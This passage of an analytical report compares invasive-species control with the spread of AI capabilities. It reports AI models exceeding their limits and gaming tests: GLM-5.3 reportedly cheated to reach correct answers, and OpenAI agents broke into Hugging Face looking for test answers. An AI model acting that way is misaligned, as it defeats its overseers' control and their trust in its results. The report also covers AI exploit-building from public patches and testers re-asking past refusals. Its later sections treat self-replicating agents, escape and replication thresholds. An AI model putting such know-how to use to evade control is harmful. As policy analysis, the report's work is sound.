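Animal movement was one cause. US officials pointed to new farms in the formerly forested barrier zone and to more cattle moving through it. Farther north, smugglers moved cattle between countries without inspection. A truck can carry an infested animal hundreds of kilometres in a day, well beyond the area where aircraft release sterile flies.

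The programme also had too few flies once the outbreak spread. The factory in Panama could produce about 100 million a week, enough for a narrow barrier but not for Central America and much of Mexico. A Mexican factory that had once produced up to 500 million a week closed in 2012, when the region no longer seemed to need it.

Funding came late. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced $165 million in emergency funding in December 2024, after the fly had reached Mexico, and in August 2025 it announced a $750 million factory in Texas designed to make 300 million sterile flies a week. The clearest funding failure was the lack of spare production capacity before the outbreak. Keeping a second factory idle for years would have looked wasteful, and it is hard to know whether the extra capacity would have been enough, since more sterile flies would not have stopped cattle smuggling.

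US cases grew slowly at first, reaching 27 by 28 June (Ramirez 2026, *Total confirmed screwworm cases rises to 27, 6 inactive*). The situation seemed to be improving by September, when Texas lifted restrictions in some infested zones. The United States had also begun to readmit Mexican cattle through one port in Arizona on 24 August, according to *Current Status of New World Screwworm*, a page from APHIS, the USDA agency in charge of the response.

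The total then rose by nearly 55% in about a week, to 116 on 6 November. *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations* (Kite, 2026) reports 128 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 12 November. *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026) describes the fly as still spreading. *More New World screwworm cases are detected* (Scott, 2026) reports restrictions on moving livestock in all three states. The timing does not show that imported cattle caused the rise, because flies and wild animals also cross the border.

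Recovering from the screwworm's return will be much harder than recovering from the interruption in lamprey control. Lampreys multiplied in lakes they already occupied, and crews could return to the same streams with the same poison. The screwworm has reoccupied land that took decades to clear, and until governments clear it again, they have to protect a far longer front than the one in Panama.

### Finding a tolerable level

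Many invasive species are too widespread to eradicate or hold behind a barrier. In 2021, after surveying 232 managers and specialists in Canada and the United States, the ecologists Stephanie Green and Edwin Grosholz proposed "functional eradication" for these species. Under this approach, managers keep a species below the density at which it damages the ecosystem, but only in priority places. *Limiting invasive species may be a better goal than eliminating them* (Willis 2021) reports Green's argument that the money saved by not trying to remove every last individual can protect more places.

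To find the threshold, managers have to learn how damage changes with density. In 2014, Green and colleagues did this for lionfish, an invasive predator on Atlantic coral reefs. They modelled how much the lionfish ate and how quickly native fish could replace the losses, which gave a maximum tolerable density for each reef. They then kept lionfish above or below that density on 24 reefs in the Bahamas for 18 months. The total weight of native prey fish rose by 50–70% on reefs kept below the threshold, while the weight of small native fish fell by more than half on reefs kept above it. Getting below the threshold required removing 25–92% of the lionfish, depending on the reef. This partial removal protected native fish about as well as removing every lionfish, and took 30% less time.

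Lamprey managers set their targets from historical records. In most of the lakes, they treat about five lamprey marks per 100 large lake trout as tolerable. They find the five years when the marking rate was closest to that, and use the average lamprey index from those years as the target.

These targets are only rough guides to damage. Lake Superior's index in 2025 was nearly four times its target, although its lake trout had been declared restored. Lake Erie's was only a quarter of its target, yet surveys in 2024 found 15.8 marks per 100 trout, three times the tolerable rate. One possible reason is that the number of marks per fish also depends on how many trout there are to attack. The targets also depend on which years managers use to set them. When managers changed the years for Lake Michigan, its target fell from 34,982 to 20,526. The lake's index in 2025 was slightly above the new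 target but well below the old one.

### How far to suppress

A damage threshold leaves out the cost of control. Suppose a species cannot be eradicated, holding it at *N* per cent of its maximum costs 40(1 − *N*/100), and the damage it does at that level is 0.02*N*², both in millions of dollars a year. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Level held (*N*) | Cost of control | Damage | Total |
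|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no control) | $0 | $200m | $200m |
| 50% | $20m | $50m | $70m |
| 20% | $32m | $8m | $40m |
| 10% | $36m | $2m | $38m |
| 5% | $38m | $0.5m | $38.5m |

Each further percentage point of suppression costs $0.4 million a year. When the species is at *N*%, that point prevents about $0.04*N* million in annual damage, which is $2 million at 50% but only $0.2 million at 5%. The cost and the saving are equal at 10%, where the combined cost of control and damage is lowest. Below 10%, each further point costs more than it saves.

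The example probably understates the cost of deep suppression, because the last individuals usually cost more to find. If each halving of the population cost the same amount, about $28 million a year, control would cost 40 ln(100/*N*) million dollars a year. The best population level would then be about 32%, with a total of $66 million.

When damage rises in proportion to numbers and the cost of control rises in proportion to the reduction, an intermediate level is never best, because if the first percentage point is worth removing, so is every other. If damage in the first example were 2*N*, each point removed would save $2 million and cost $0.4 million, however few of the species were left, so managers should suppress it as far as they can. If damage were only 0.3*N*, each point would cost more than it saved, and they should do nothing. An intermediate level can be best when the cost of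 control is not proportional. For example, if each halving of the population cost the same amount, damage of 2*N* would make 20% the best level.

Lamprey numbers are also at about 10% of their peak, but that is not necessarily the best level. *Recommendations for assessing sea lamprey damages* (2003) points out that the programme chose which streams to treat by how many lampreys it could kill for a given amount of control, which does not necessarily produce the greatest economic benefit. Lampreys do more damage where they attack scarce or valuable fish, so treating a stream with fewer lampreys may sometimes prevent more damage.

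## AI hacking capabilities in 2026: preparing before they spread

Once an AI model is public, nobody can keep the number of copies down the way crews control sea lampreys by poisoning streams year after year. Most of the remaining work is to reduce the harm the model can do, which for hacking mainly means fixing software before attackers exploit it. In 2026, defenders had less than five months between the announcement of an AI model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish and the release of an open-weight model with similar skills.

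### The April models

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and kept it off general sale. It gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would exploit known but unpatched flaws more often within months, because such models shorten the time between discovering a flaw and attacking it.

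AISI has tracked AI hacking since 2023 and counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, among the largest jumps it has seen. The size of the jump was hard to measure at first because, according to Anthropic, no public test of exploit-building was difficult enough for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff instead had the model look for unknown flaws and then attack them. Harder tests, including ExploitBench, soon followed.

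Mythos Preview stood out because it could both find flaws and turn them into working attacks by itself. However, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed better results than Mythos on several tasks.

### How far behind open weights are

In July AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models at hacking. It used 70 narrow tasks, such as taking apart a program to see how it works or breaking weak encryption. Their difficulty ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to ones for people with ten years' experience, though only eight were at the hardest level. Each model had five attempts at each task.

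AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, did worse than a closed model that was not a leader at hacking even when it came out.

The open-weight models were cheap to use. At advertised prices, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks.

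AISI considers the network attack simulations weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it used only a few of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. On the other hand, the testers did not try as hard to get the best out of the open-weight models as a determined attacker would.

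None of this showed whether open-weight models could match the April jump. Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, tested Kimi K3 on the same network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If the true rate is one in ten, an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs about seven attempts for an even chance of success.

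GLM-5.3 came closer in August. An Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had warned that this would happen, so it is not a neutral judge. But Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who often defends open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 crosses the threshold. In October Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

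Other evidence suggests a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) combines many hacking tests into one score and places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, that matches the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The model's results also need careful interpretation. The security company Irregular saw it succeed at multistage attacks but caught it breaking instructions in separate tests, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

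| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's internal tests | Models from January–September 2025 | Various | 6–10 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Combined hacking score | GLM-5.3 | The frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
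| Building complete attacks | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Under 5 months |

GLM-5.3 has probably reached roughly the closed models' April level at building attacks, but the closed models have improved since then. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models had averaged 76.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than in general. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months across all capabilities since January 2026.

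### How a capability spreads without the file

Developers outside Anthropic could build something similar to Mythos Preview without its weights. The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. By 2024, four years after GPT-3 appeared, 29 organizations had trained a total of 56 models that each used more computing power than GPT-3, according to a count cited by Bernardi and colleagues.

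Developers also learn from what others publish. The general technique of letting a model practise a task and rewarding success is well known, and it works well for hacking because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 this way.

A third way is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this would explain why Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a rival that collected Claude's answers would get few examples of such attacks to train on. If so, the filters on a hosted model slow the spread of hacking capabilities as well as stopping individual users.

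The evidence for that is weak. Moonshot may simply not have given Kimi K3 as much hacking practice as Z.AI gave GLM-5.3. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 was also available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, although Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Filters also cannot prevent a developer from training the skill directly.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

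In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release engineered viruses, that some people will try, and that society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such AI from most people indefinitely.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever models are most capable at a given time. Training them takes enormous computing clusters, so there are few developers to watch. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. At first only the frontier developers have it, but the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

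Policies against misuse target a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous after better models exist. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

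She proposes using the adaptation buffer to prepare. This is the time between when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and when it is widely available. One way to lengthen it is to delay the capability's spread, for example by keeping new frontier models closed for some months or years. The other is to see the capability coming earlier through better forecasts. AI companies can run trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, so that defenders can start preparing before models are good enough to cause a disaster. The shortage of hard tests in April 2026 made hacking capabilities harder to forecast.

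Toner does not promise that this will work. She doubts that society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Even a single threat could leave too little time to adapt, or the necessary changes could be too hard for the companies that run power and water systems. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She leaves out the risk that AI systems themselves escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

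Toner makes a strong case that permanent restriction will fail, but not that adaptation will succeed. A six-month delay can prevent a lot of harm if good defences are possible, but otherwise it mostly postpones the harm. Someone who believes good defences are impossible therefore has reason to accept far more intrusive controls. Toner notes that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. They disagree with her less than the public debate suggests.

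### Where to intervene

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the time before a capability spreads. In their account, someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and further damage follows. Adaptation addresses the last three steps.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into handing over passwords. A company can practise avoidance by making staff contact details harder to collect, and the police can deter the criminal with a credible threat of punishment. As a defence against emails that still arrive, the company can train employees to spot them and let very few people open sensitive files. Remedy means trying to limit the harm if the criminal gets in. For an attack on a power station, it might mean spare equipment and rapid repair plans.

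The measures Toner suggests against hacking, many of which do not require AI, fit the same scheme. She wants a large effort to help infrastructure companies improve their security, new AI abilities built into widely used defensive software, and plans for recovering from a major attack.

Preventing harmful use of open-weight models is difficult because nobody can see how people use private copies. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals gain more from models they can run privately than from restricted frontier ones. One person could direct a team of AI agents through an entire break-in. Early-access programmes don't stop people from trying this, but they can leave fewer flaws to exploit.

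### Did defenders use the time?

Defenders using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is a substantial result for a few months' work, and it would not have happened the same way if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, so the number found is a poor measure of how much safer people became.

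Organizations are slow to install fixes, even for serious flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to deal with half of these flaws after a fix was available, and that about 8% were still open after a year.

GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, if the later reported date of 28 August is right. Suppose half the remaining vulnerable systems receive a fix every 55 days. If the fix is available *R* days before the weights, the share still exposed when the weights come out is 0.5^(*R*/55).

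| Fix available | Still exposed on 28 August | If the weights had come 60 days later | If users had installed fixes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 60 days later | 35% | 16% | 12% |
| 90 days later | 51% | 24% | 26% |
| 120 days later | 75% | 35% | 56% |

The buffer was therefore long enough to protect most systems from flaws that defenders found and fixed early, but too short for those fixed in July or August. A longer delay and faster installation help equally when a fix is available 60 days before the weights. The delay helps more with later fixes, and faster installation helps more with earlier ones. The table somewhat overstates protection for the earliest fixes, because the halving rule would leave only 1% of flaws open after a year, compared with Verizon's figure of 8%.

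Even if defenders use the buffer perfectly, they cannot fix flaws that nobody has found yet, and fixing those flaws later gives attackers a new opportunity. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends users the finished update. It describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can work out what they repair. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this.

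KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The goal was a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it. The testers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the public changes to the code, and told it to look for fixes that users did not yet have. The model then chose the flaws and planned the attack without further help.

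Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to LINUX.ORG.RU, and relied on a previously undisclosed flaw. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on it, so software makers can still make attacks much harder.

For new flaws, the relevant comparison is thus between the time users take to receive a fix and the time an attacker needs to work backwards from it, rather than a lag of several months. Working backwards from a Firefox fix takes at most two days with GLM-5.3. Mozilla and others can give attackers less time by publishing the code for a fix closer to when they deliver it to users. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the harmful page.

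Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of serious damage. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October", along with reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. He still largely stands by his view, though nervously, but no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for an expensive and difficult adjustment.

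October's disclosures are hard to interpret. A rise can be a sign that the preparation is working, because defenders are finding more flaws to disclose. It can also overwhelm the people who have to write and install the fixes. The number of successful attacks on systems for which a fix already existed would be a better measure of whether defenders used the buffer well.

### Do released models become less dangerous?

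The weights of a released model stay the same, but defenders can fix the software it might be used to attack. They can run GLM-5.3 themselves to search for flaws an attacker might find with it, and each flaw they fix leaves attackers with fewer to exploit.

Suppose a model can exploit 1,000 flaws in software in current use. Each month, defenders fix a fifth of the remaining flaws and programmers introduce 50 new exploitable ones. About 300 are left after a year, and the number eventually levels off at 250, when defenders fix 50 a month. If programmers check their code with the same model before shipping it and catch nine in ten of the new flaws, about 90 are left after a year and the number levels off at 25. These figures are invented, but they show why regular checks before shipping matter more in the long run than one large clean-up.

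A released model becomes less dangerous only if defences improve faster than people find ways to get more out of it. Some equipment, such as old medical devices and factory controls, may never receive updates. And although the original weights do not change, people can fine-tune copies or write better software to direct them, so a modified system may be better at hacking next year than the original is today.

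The prospects are worse in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can update human immune systems that way. A virus that is dangerous today will still be dangerous in ten years unless people develop a vaccine or treatment, produce enough of it and distribute it. A model that could help someone make that virus would therefore remain useful to an attacker for much longer than a list of software flaws. One successful attack could also do far more damage, because a virus can spread from person to person.

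Biological attacks are vulnerable in a way that hacking is not, because the attacker needs physical materials and laboratory work. Toner suggests screening orders for custom-made DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving outbreak detection, and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses at once. These defences would help against attacks aided by any model, including those already released, but most take years to build.

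There may not be that much time. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that can help novices create known pathogens. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking, and the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. Developers therefore have more reason to keep dangerous biology out of a model's training data than to keep hacking out.

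## How AI models resemble invasive species and how they differ

When killing rats did not help, conservationists in the Seychelles protected parrots with rat-proof nest boxes. Fixing software before attackers exploit it similarly protects the target without removing the threat. Containment and suppression also have AI counterparts, but methods that work on plants and animals can fail on model weights. The table compares the eight cases.

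| Case | How it multiplies | Who or what moves it | Visible when rare? | Can one survivor restore it? | Who benefits from it | Response and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Caulerpa* seaweed | Fragments regrow | Aquarium owners, boat anchors | Only to divers nearby | Yes | Aquarium owners | California eradicated it, but Mediterranean countries did not |
| GLM-5.3 | People copy the file | Z.AI, then anyone who downloads it | Before release, but not afterwards | Yes | Businesses, researchers, defenders | Z.AI tested it for two weeks, then published the weights |
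| Fire ants | Queens breed | Freight, hay, nursery plants, the ants themselves | Partly | Yes, one nest is enough | Nobody | Eradication worked on six small outbreaks but not, so far, on the main one |
| LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | People copy the file | People who share it | No | Yes | Ordinary users, researchers, abusers | Both recalls failed |
| Spongy moth | Females lay hundreds of eggs | Vehicles, garden furniture | Yes, with scent traps | Rarely | Nobody | The front advances over 80% more slowly than it used to |
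| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | They did not, because Anthropic kept the weights | Nobody | Yes, on known servers | No outside copies are known | Customers, defenders | Anthropic withdrew both within hours and restored access after 19 days |
| Sea lamprey and screwworm | Breeding | Canals, cattle trucks, the animals themselves | Partly | A few survivors can | Nobody | Control cut lampreys by about 90%, but the screwworm barrier failed in 2023 |
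| AI hacking skills | Developers train new models | Published methods, copied outputs | Only through testing | No survivor is needed | Attackers and defenders | Defenders had less than five months to prepare |

These are well-documented cases, not a random sample, so they can show why responses succeed or fail but not how often.

### What the cases have in common

The clearest successes came where people could reach every part of the hazard. Californian divers could search an entire lagoon, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it and its cloud partners ran every copy. Early detection was not enough in Monaco, where no authority took responsibility for the seaweed while it was small.

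People carry most of these hazards over long distances, even the animals that can travel by themselves. Governments therefore often achieve more by controlling trade and transport than by pursuing the species. The equivalent for AI is to work through hosting sites and cloud companies. Some people will evade such controls, as cattle smugglers and the people who archived deleted image models did.

Several programmes got into trouble after they seemed to be working. Governments cut fire ant funding when the ants had become scarce, and Mexico's sterile fly factory closed eleven years before the screwworm got past the barrier. In Lake Ontario, the damage from missed lamprey treatments showed up only later. A few months without visible harm after an AI release are also weak evidence that the release was safe, because attackers need time to learn what a model can do.

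### Where model weights behave differently

Killing most of the pests in a field improves that year's harvest, but deleting most copies of a model achieves little, as the failed recalls showed, because the remaining copies can be duplicated perfectly at almost no cost. This favours preventing a release over removing copies later. Perfect copying also helps defenders, since what testers learn from one copy of GLM-5.3 applies to every other unaltered copy.

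Small animal populations often die out by chance, whereas files do not. Suppose each animal breeds at rate *b* and dies at a lower rate *d*, and ignore the need to find a mate. A population founded by *n* animals then has a chance of dying out equal to

(*d*/*b*)ⁿ.

If an introduced species breeds one and a half times as fast as it dies, a group of ten animals dies out about 2% of the time, while a single animal's line dies out about 67% of the time. Border inspectors who intercept nine of the ten will therefore often prevent an invasion. A model file on a hard drive almost never disappears on its own, so stopping nine people from leaking the model achieves little if a tenth succeeds. Developers should therefore put more effort into securing weights before release. A BitTorrent download does stop working when the last person sharing it disconnects, but this mostly removes models that few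 people want.

Many people deliberately spread AI models because they find them useful, whereas nobody in Brisbane wants fire ants. The only drawbacks of eradicating the ants are the expense of the work and its side effects. Restricting a model also deprives its users of whatever they would have done with it, so a broad restriction needs a stronger justification.

A narrower restriction might keep most of the benefits of open weights. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that the companies did not ask for every model to be open in their letter defending open weights. They imagined cheap, specialized open models doing much of the work, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems".

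Useful models can also be used for defence, much as screwworm programmes use sterilized flies against wild ones. But the Center for AI Safety thinks attackers generally have the advantage. If someone used AI to release a deadly pathogen, another model might help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

Large models need powerful hardware, much as the tropical seaweed *Caulerpa*, which died in the Japanese winter, needs warm water. An ordinary laptop cannot run GLM-5.3, for example. Governments can therefore restrict the use of the largest models through chip suppliers and cloud companies. This control weakens as chips and compression improve, so any plan that relies on scarce hardware should estimate how long the scarcity will last.

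Newer models also displace older ones. The LLaMA leak mattered less once Meta had published a better model, so chasing old files is seldom worth much effort. Displacement reduces the use of an older model but not the capability, because the newer model can usually do whatever the older one did. It also takes time, and people were still making deepfakes with Stable Diffusion models in early 2026. Both are reasons to concentrate on the next release and on defences that work against any model.

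People who evade AI controls adapt faster than pests do. Insects become resistant to a poison over generations, but a person can read a new rule and find a way around it the same day. Some nudification services, for example, take payment in Telegram Stars to avoid the checks that banks make. Governments should therefore have people regularly try to defeat their controls. They should also prefer defences that still work when attackers know about them, such as fixing the flaw that an attack would exploit. The threat of prosecution also deters some people, which is an advantage that pest control lacks.

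### Pythons and abandoned robots

AI-controlled machines resemble animals more than model weights do, because each machine is a separate object in a particular place. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) compares such machines, when abandoned, to the Burmese pythons in Florida's Everglades. The pythons probably descend from a few pets that people released before 1985. Research cited in the article found that raccoon and opossum numbers have fallen by 99%. Florida now pays hunters to kill the snakes, but Stone and Stone think the state is losing.

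An abandoned self-driving taxi could go on carrying passengers and paying for its own electricity, and if it injured someone, there might be nobody to sue. Even a known owner might be unable to pay for the damage, just as no pet owner could pay to restore the Everglades.

Stone and Stone suggest licensing inventors, manufacturers and owners, tagging each risky machine, and considering criminal penalties for releasing one without control. A python eventually dies, but a machine might last for decades, so regulators could require off switches or parts that wear out. Owners might also have to show on demand that they control a machine by getting it to follow an instruction. If the machine failed to respond in time, the regulator could treat it as abandoned.

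A licence fee would depend on how hard the machine would be to find and destroy. An owner who disposed of the machine properly would get some or all of the fee back, but if it were abandoned, the money would go to whoever captured it. Florida had no such fund when its pythons escaped.

This scheme works only if inspectors can identify and count the machines. Nobody can tag every copy of a downloaded model, and a bounty for deleting copies would encourage people to make more of them. Paying in advance is a more useful idea. Before publishing weights, a developer could contribute to a fund for fixing the software flaws that the model will help attackers exploit. Governments would still have to estimate the cost of these fixes and collect from developers abroad.

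### The dispute over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) examines AI systems that, unlike ordinary machines, could copy themselves, vary, and pass on their differences. It distinguishes two ways such systems might evolve. In a breeder scenario, people choose which versions reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, versions compete in an open environment, and those that reproduce best become common whether or not anyone wants them.

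The paper draws on decades of experiments with digital evolution, such as Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes how such experiments have produced parasites, and parasites that live on other parasites. Müller and colleagues fear that AI could evolve in similar ways outside the laboratory. Any imperfect control would then favour the systems that got around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

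AI might also adapt much faster than bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit abilities that earlier versions acquired, and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that bacteria sometimes copy resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and that an AI system might similarly find and add code it needs. Müller and colleagues therefore want strict control over replication. They also want regulators to treat model variants as genetic material and to change incentives that might favour deception.

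The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people who warn of AI going feral exaggerate how close that danger is. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that people are domesticating AI. According to the paper's abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent planners direct it. Developers and their customers can select for obedience, so competition between AI systems need not produce selfish ones.

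Müller and colleagues object that nobody has central control over open-weight models. They are easy to copy and alter, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without a common plan, and their different preferences produced very different dogs. On this view, a criminal who fine-tunes a model for hacking is also breeding it, but for a harmful purpose.

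That is a reasonable point about evolution, but it gives little reassurance about released weights. If many people prefer models that evade filters, such models will become common even though people, rather than natural selection, chose them. The distinction matters more when deciding how to respond, because governments can prosecute human breeders, and natural selection cannot be deterred that way.

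The two sides also disagree about whether more capable AI will be harder to control. Farmers select cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, but Müller and colleagues point out that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the cognitive advantage that lets people control it. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs only choose moves, while AI agents can now operate computers. The Center for AI Safety reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. This fits Boudry's view that AI systems have no drive to survive, but it also shows that they can escape without one.

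Boudry accepts that some AI systems will plausibly go feral one day, reproducing without human supervision, and that people would probably find them very hard to eliminate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of humanity, partly because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. This argument fits invasive species poorly. Established predators and prey have had time to adapt to each other, but Guam's native forest birds had not adapted to the brown treesnake, which wiped out most of them.

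In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, they write, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also argue that even human breeders could make a disastrous mistake, because testers can observe how a complex system behaves without fully understanding how it works and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

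In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this lack of understanding carries some risk, but notes that animal breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. He mainly objects that the precautionary principle leaves out what people lose by going without a technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He acknowledges that even the principle's critics make an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks. But he doubts that expertise in building AI qualifies someone to predict whether it will develop drives like those of evolved animals.

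The Rio wording partly meets Boudry's objection because it calls for "cost-effective measures", which requires some attention to cost. Preparing for the worst outcome whatever the cost goes further and could justify almost any restriction. Both sides nevertheless agree on the most direct precaution, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry endorses. Few legitimate users need an agent that spreads without permission, so a ban would probably impose little burden and would be worthwhile even if the danger were remote. Restricting all open-weight models would impose a much greater burden, so the case for it depends far more on how likely and how near the danger is.

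### Thresholds for AI that reproduces

Regulators would need a way to tell when an AI system is close to evolving by itself. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing five properties of an AI system and the software around it. The table shows how these properties apply to a downloaded model file and to an imagined agent that spreads itself.

| Property | Downloaded model file | Self-spreading agent |
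|---|---|---|
| Replication | People copy it | It starts new copies of itself |
| Inheritance | Copies keep all earlier fine-tuning | Copies also keep memories, instructions and tools |
| Variation | People fine-tune or combine models | It can also alter itself |
| Selection | People choose which versions to keep | Versions that avoid shutdown also survive |
| Access to other systems | Whatever its user provides | Whatever it can obtain |

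Downloaded AI models already undergo inheritance, variation and selection because people copy them, modify them and choose which versions to keep using. The models cannot copy themselves, but someone could give an ordinary model tools that let it do so. Assessing only the model would therefore miss part of the danger.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record where each version came from and what they changed. They would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would have to be able to revoke each version and show in advance that it obeys shutdown commands. These rules suit hosted agents much better than open weights, because nobody can revoke a private copy or make an anonymous user keep records. Each rule is either met or not, so the rules do not measure how close a system is to spreading out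 of control.

Ecological models might provide such measures. Geist and colleagues propose using indicators from theoretical ecology to assess AI risk, and they derive three from population and ecosystem models as examples. In the simplest population models, the key quantity is the average number of successors each individual leaves. A population grows if that number is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

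Suppose each agent makes 20 attempts to copy itself before someone shuts it down. If 4% succeed, each leaves 0.8 successors on average, and 100 agents dwindle to about 11 after ten generations. If 6% succeed, each leaves 1.2, and 100 agents become about 620. Defenders would therefore not have to block every attempt, and a small improvement in security could determine whether the agents spread or die out.

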